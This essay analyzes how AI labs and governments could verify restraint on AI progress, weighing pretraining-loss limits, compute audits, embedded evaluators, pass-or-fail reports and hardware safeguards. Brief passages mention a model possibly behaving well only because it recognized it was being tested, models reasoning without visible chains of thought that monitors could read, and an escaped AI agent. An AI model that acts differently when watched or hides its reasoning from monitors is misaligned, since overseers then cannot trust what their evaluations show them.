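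The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about its pace. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei applauded this hotline in his November essay. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an escaped American agent attacked Chinese computers and Beijing took the attack for a deliberate operation. The 1963 hotline played roughly the same role for nuclear weapons. But the new channel is for reporting accidents, so a government could use it faithfully while racing as fast as it can.

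Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

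In 1958, Soviet and Western scientists worked out how to monitor a nuclear test ban before the moratorium began. Washington and Beijing, by contrast, have not announced any limit on AI development that inspectors could check. A Chinese official who wants to know whether Anthropic's pretraining run has really waited until January has only Amodei's word for it, like everyone else.

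## Ways of showing restraint compared

A company could offer that official better evidence of restraint than its chief executive's word, but he would learn other things from most kinds of evidence too. Four questions help compare them. Does the evidence prove that the company is holding back? Does it reveal how capable the company is? Does it leak the methods the company used to become that capable? Could the company produce the same evidence without slowing down?

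### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. One milestone could be a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative capabilities will appear when loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and Denain put the recent decline at about 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would go from the 0.732 of its November model to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. Developers would therefore have to agree on a limit of 0.70 by about February 2027, before OpenAI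 passed it.

Loss has advantages as a limit because it sums up broad ability in one number, it keeps falling after models have reached top scores on ordinary tests, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit.

His first is that loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures he used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capability index:

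| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost. It could change how quickly training winds down, or give the model a goal other than predicting the next piece of text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't notice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because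 it would give every Z in the test zero probability. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but for subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to draw out abilities the company had hidden. They might still disagree about what counts as gaming, since a company can have good reasons to change its training goal.

A company, by contrast, would have to make its product worse or lie about it to look weaker on a capability index. Kaplan regards this as a strong argument for the index. But a company could still submit a model in a poor configuration, so someone else should choose how to test it.

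Even honest companies can't compare their losses directly. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 125 and has an average loss of 0.64. Both have a total loss of 80, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second seems 20 percent better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test, and Mowshowitz is content at first to compare each company's models only with that company's other models. That would be enough for a speed limit, which depends on how much a company's own models have improved.

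The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. If a training task rewards the wrong thing, intense training on it strengthens the bad behavior. Anthropic gave four recent models an automated audit for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to show whether heavier reinforcement learning is more dangerous than stronger pretraining. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized the test. OpenAI has also found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors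 less to read.

Besides showing a company's position, a loss curve can reveal which stages of training produced its progress. Mowshowitz inferred from OpenAI's curve that its pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A competitor can make the same inference when deciding where to put its own researchers.

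A rival also would not learn from a company's loss whether the company was preparing to sprint. While a limit holds, researchers can keep discovering better training methods, which someone may steal. If the limit ends or the company breaks it, the company can use all of these methods at once. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. The Soviet Union's hidden preparations for nuclear tests in 1961 had a similar effect. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, because even a temporary delay gives people time, but they would prefer one that also slowed the search for better methods.

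### Counting and inspecting compute

Slowing that search means limiting the compute that researchers use for it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly declare how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the declarations. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that the company isn't using other chips. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule needs both checks, even if the rule doesn't mention compute. For example, a company that has promised not to use its newest model for research could break the promise on unmonitored chips.

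Inspectors can do the first check by sampling. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from randomly chosen chips, compare them with the developer's records and rerun parts of the training to verify those records. If one chip in a hundred is doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of those chips 95 percent of the time. But sampling can't find a chip that is missing from the list, so inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory onward.

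Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train makes both checks more important. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, about 11,600 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, and 1,160 could complete a run of 10^25. A data center with 200,000 chips could do either with less than 6 percent of its capacity, and satellite images would show no difference. Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its research could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. If so, a limit on single runs would slow nobody down, but a limit on a company's total research compute could still slow its progress.

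A cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research is also fairly robust to small violations. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a company that cuts the share from 50 to 10 percent keeps about 45 percent of its research speed. If it secretly uses another 5 percent of its compute, it keeps about 55 percent, which is a useful gain but far from full speed. The company can prove compliance by publishing only percentages, which don't reveal how many chips it has or how good its models are.

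The easier way to cheat is to relabel capability research as something else. Almost any experiment that makes a model more useful could pass for product development, and plenty of safety research also improves capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the most robust definition would count everything a company does, but this would leave no exempt compute for safety work. They prefer to exempt some activities and count doubtful cases as capability research, since wrongly restricting harmless work matters less than missing work that speeds up progress. They also ignore activities that use little compute, which makes auditing easier but would become a loophole if researchers found an important improvement using little compute.

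The main alternative to a compute cap is a deployment lag, which lets companies do as much research as they like, but only with older models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows research at once, while a lag has more of its effect later. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short lag. To verify a lag, an auditor would have to know which model is running on every chip, which is more intrusive than checking how the company divides up its compute.

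### Measuring the work itself

In September, Anthropic published measurements of compute, AI's share of its research, and human oversight of its agents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) suggests giving the last two at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

AI's share of the research bears on recursive self-improvement, the main danger that pacing is meant to reduce. Rivals would have reason to doubt a company's promise to keep people in charge of its research if the share kept rising. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, so tracking such numbers over time could provide evidence of a company's conduct. But a high share would also suggest to competitors that the company had a strong internal model. The figure also depends on what counts as work done by AI. A company could lower it by having an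 employee approve each experiment that an agent designed, even if the agent still did the thinking.

A company can improve its oversight without slowing down. Better oversight makes a fast company safer, and rivals should welcome it, but they can't judge from it whether that company will pull ahead. Disclosing oversight practices also reveals little that would help rivals train a model. This makes oversight a good subject for early agreements between companies that don't yet trust each other enough to slow down.

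Kaplan suggests keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it hard to distort all of these consistently. But publishing them all would also show its competitors in detail where it stood, so the case for combining measures is strongest when only a few people see the results.

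### Who sees the evidence, and when

The same measurement can reassure or alarm a rival depending on how it arrives.

| Arrangement | Does it prove restraint? | Does it expose position? | Does it leak method? | How could a company game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Only if progress visibly slows | Yes | Somewhat | Choose which models and tests to include |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, as far as their access goes | Only to the evaluators | Only if they leak | Keep some work out of their sight |
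| Pass-or-fail report | Only if the limit is holding the company back | Roughly | Hardly | Stay below the limit while preparing to sprint |
| Simultaneous exchange | Only if progress visibly slows | Yes, on both sides | Somewhat | Submit false figures |
| Delayed release | Only afterward | Only the earlier position | Older methods | Finish before the figures come out |

Embedded evaluators do best on these tests because they can examine detailed evidence without passing it on. In September, Amodei described them as the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. By the end of November, he had reported that Anthropic had begun working with some, and had included them among five principles for legislation. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

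METR's October review of Anthropic shows how outsiders can report on secret evidence. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR shared its broadest conclusions freely and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A rival can therefore see where the gaps are and decide how far to trust METR about them. The arrangement still requires judgment, since much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

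Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own employees. American supervisors keep their ratings of banks confidential, so the public has to rely on them much as it would rely on the evaluators. But the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that Fed supervisors had identified problems at the bank without making it fix them quickly enough. Supervisors at least have legal powers, whereas evaluators who are there by invitation may only be able to threaten to speak out. A foreign government would also have reason to doubt evaluators chosen by an American company.

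### A pass-or-fail report

Evaluators could reveal still less by reporting only whether a lab is below an agreed limit. Suppose two labs may not build a model that scores above 105 on a capability index, and Lab A is at 100 and Lab B is at 94. Publishing both scores would show each lab that the gap is six points, while a pass-or-fail report would show only that the other has complied.

A pass still reveals something about a lab's position. Lab B knows its own score, so it can work out that Lab A is at most 11 points ahead. If Lab B had thought that A's score was equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 115, the pass lowers its best guess from 102.5 to 97.5. Lab B now thinks it is 3.5 points behind when it is really six behind. The more limits the evaluators test against, the more the reports reveal. With a limit at every fifth point, the reports would come close to revealing the scores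 themselves.

Hiding the gap helps most when the race is decisive and the labs are close. At the recent pace of Anthropic's internal models, about 3.5 points a month, Lab B is less than two months behind. If neither lab knows this, neither has such a precise reason to skip tests. But if the scores were 100 and 70, publishing them would probably make the race safer, because Lab A could slow down and still stay ahead.

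The labs can't get both benefits by publishing only wide gaps, because not publishing would then reveal that the gap is narrow. They have to choose a publication rule before they know the scores and follow it even when the results are inconvenient.

Hiding the gap can also cause false alarms. Suppose Lab A releases a product much better than Lab B expected. If B has seen A's scores, it can check whether the product fits the trend, but if it has seen only a series of passes, it may suspect a secret program or a careless evaluator. American officials faced a similar problem in 1960, when they had little evidence about Soviet missiles and greatly overestimated their number.

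Measurement error makes this worse near the limit. Suppose test results vary around the true score with a standard deviation of two points. A lab at 100 will almost never fail by accident, but an honest lab at 103 will fail about one test in six. A rival that saw a published result of 105.4 could recognize that the excess was small and probably accidental, but a bare "fail" looks the same whether the lab is half a point over the limit or 20. The evaluator could wait for a result above 109 before reporting a failure, but then a lab that had cheated and reached 107 would still pass five times out of six. It would be better to repeat the test before reporting anything. The average of four independent tests has half the standard deviation of a single test, so the lab at 103 would fail about one time in 44.

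The hardest problem is that both labs could pass while racing as fast as they can, because complying with the limit takes no restraint until a lab reaches it. A limit on speed would be more informative. An evaluator could report whether a lab's best internal model had improved by more than, say, three points in a quarter. Passing would then show that the lab was moving slowly without revealing to a rival whether it had started from 90 or 100. The evaluator would have to see every internal model, though, since a lab could otherwise withhold its strongest one.

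### Exchanging figures and releasing them late

A company that fears being the only one to disclose, as OpenAI was for twelve days, could give its figures to a third party on the condition that all the companies' figures be released together. Companies that don't trust a third party could use a cryptographic commitment instead. Each would first publish a code computed from its figures. The code would reveal nothing about the figures, but it would no longer match them if the company changed them. Once all the codes were public, the companies would release their figures. This prevents a company from adjusting its figures after seeing a competitor's, but it doesn't prove that the original figures were true.

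As with Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, an exchange applies the same terms to both sides, but the side with more to hide gives up more. It may still suit companies that already know roughly where their competitors stand, since they would give up little.

Delayed publication protects a company's position because the figures soon become outdated. If Anthropic had published its internal scores three months late, competitors would have seen a score of 175.8 in November, when Anthropic's best model was at 186.3. But three months is longer than the response window of about 2.6 months in Gan's model, so the figures would be useless for catching a close rival that cheats. Delayed publication works better as a check on evaluators. If evaluators reported in January that a company had passed, and the full data came out in July, outsiders could see whether the pass had been justified.

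### What contest designers have learned about silence

Economists who study innovation contests usually want people to work harder. A government that wants companies to slow down can apply their results in reverse, with some care.

*Contests for Experimentation* (Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu, 2017) considers contestants who don't know whether an innovation is possible. Suppose two teams each think there is a 50 percent chance that it is. If it is possible, each team has a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the middle of the contest. A team that hasn't succeeded by then lowers its estimate to 33 percent. If it learns that its competitor hasn't succeeded either, its estimate drops to 20 percent and it may quit. If it learns that its competitor has succeeded, it knows the innovation is possible, though it may have lost the prize.

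The organizer can keep both teams working by hiding their results and letting everyone who succeeds before the deadline share the prize. Halac and colleagues show that under some conditions this is the best design for encouraging innovation. The prize must be shared because a contestant in a secret winner-takes-all contest would worry that someone had already won. If successes are public, contestants innovate most when the winner takes everything.

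In *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir study a contest in which a team must make a partial advance before the final one. News of a partial advance encourages other teams by showing that it is possible, but also discourages them by showing that they are behind. Sometimes the organizer does best to stay silent at first, while the teams are still optimistic, and announce progress later, when teams without results have begun to doubt that the advance is possible.

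For someone who wants restraint, news of failure is therefore safer to publish than news of success. A company that has spent heavily on an approach that failed could slow its competitors by telling them, if they believe it. News of a breakthrough is most dangerous when others had begun to doubt the approach. Pachocki's forecast of transformative capabilities at a particular loss may have had a little of this effect, though he made it to argue for a limit.

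The comparison is weaker if AI companies are already confident that more progress is possible, because they would then learn mainly about their relative position. It is also limited because contest organizers decide who gets the prize, and no one has that power over AI. But the importance of prize sharing in these models suggests another approach, reducing what a company or country can gain by breaking an agreement.

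### Making defection less profitable

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two kinds of agreement that countries could make if AI chips had a secure component that can check what each chip is doing. In the first, the chips produce trustworthy records of their use, and countries respond if the records show a violation. In the second, the chips block forbidden work, and the countries update the rules by jointly signing new instructions.

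Records help only if someone reads them in time and acts on them. Chips that enforce the rules reduce the gain from cheating even if nobody notices the cheating. In Gan's payoffs, cheating against a restrained rival is worth 3.2. Suppose that a cheater has to work around the chips, so its chance of gaining full control is *q*, and the two countries otherwise share control equally. Cheating is then worth 1.6 + 1.6*q*. If *q* is 50 percent, the cheater gets 2.4, less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. The restrained country gets 1.4 instead of 0.6, which is more than the 1.0 from joining the race. Whatever its rival does, each country now does better by holding back. Even imperfect chips can achieve this, as long as they keep *q* below about 56 percent.

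Chips with a component that enforces rules would first have to be made in large numbers. Countries already own millions of chips without one, and a determined government might manage to tamper with the new ones. Whoever controlled the signing of new rules would have great power over everyone else's AI, so each country would probably demand a veto. However, the chips could enforce a rule without revealing how capable their owner's models are, so a country could keep its position in the race and its methods secret.

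A leader can also give the follower less reason to defect by promising it a share of what the leader's AI produces. Countries receive civilian nuclear help under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as part of a similar bargain, though that treaty also relies on inspections. A large enough share could work without inspections, because a follower that expects to benefit from the leader's AI has less to gain by racing in secret.

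Suppose winning the race is worth 10, and losing is worth nothing unless the leader shares. A follower that races in secret wins with probability *p*. Racing lowers the follower's payoff by 1 through expense and danger, and the added danger lowers the leader's payoff by 2. If the leader promises the follower a share worth *s* from its own gains, the follower will stay out as long as *p*(10 − *s*) is no more than 1. The leader will offer at most 10*p* + 2, which is what it would lose if the follower raced.

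| Follower's chance of winning | Smallest share that keeps it out | Most the leader would offer | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 2.5 | Not needed |
| 12% | 1.7 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 15% | 3.3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.0 | No |
| 40% | 7.5 | 6.0 | No |

With these numbers, sharing works only if the follower's chance of winning is between 10 and about 15 percent. A follower further behind would stay out of the race even without being offered a share, and a closer one would want more than the leader would give. The range is wider if the leader loses less by sharing than the follower gains, which may be true of software and medical discoveries that are cheap to copy.

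The follower also has to believe that the leader will hand over the promised share after it has won. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan offered to share his planned missile defense with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him and replied that the United States wouldn't even share its milking machines. A leader could make its promise more credible by giving the follower early access to finished products, which would leave the gap between them about the same. If it instead shared training methods and raised the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 20 percent, the follower would want three times as large a share to stay out, and the leader would no longer be willing to give that much.
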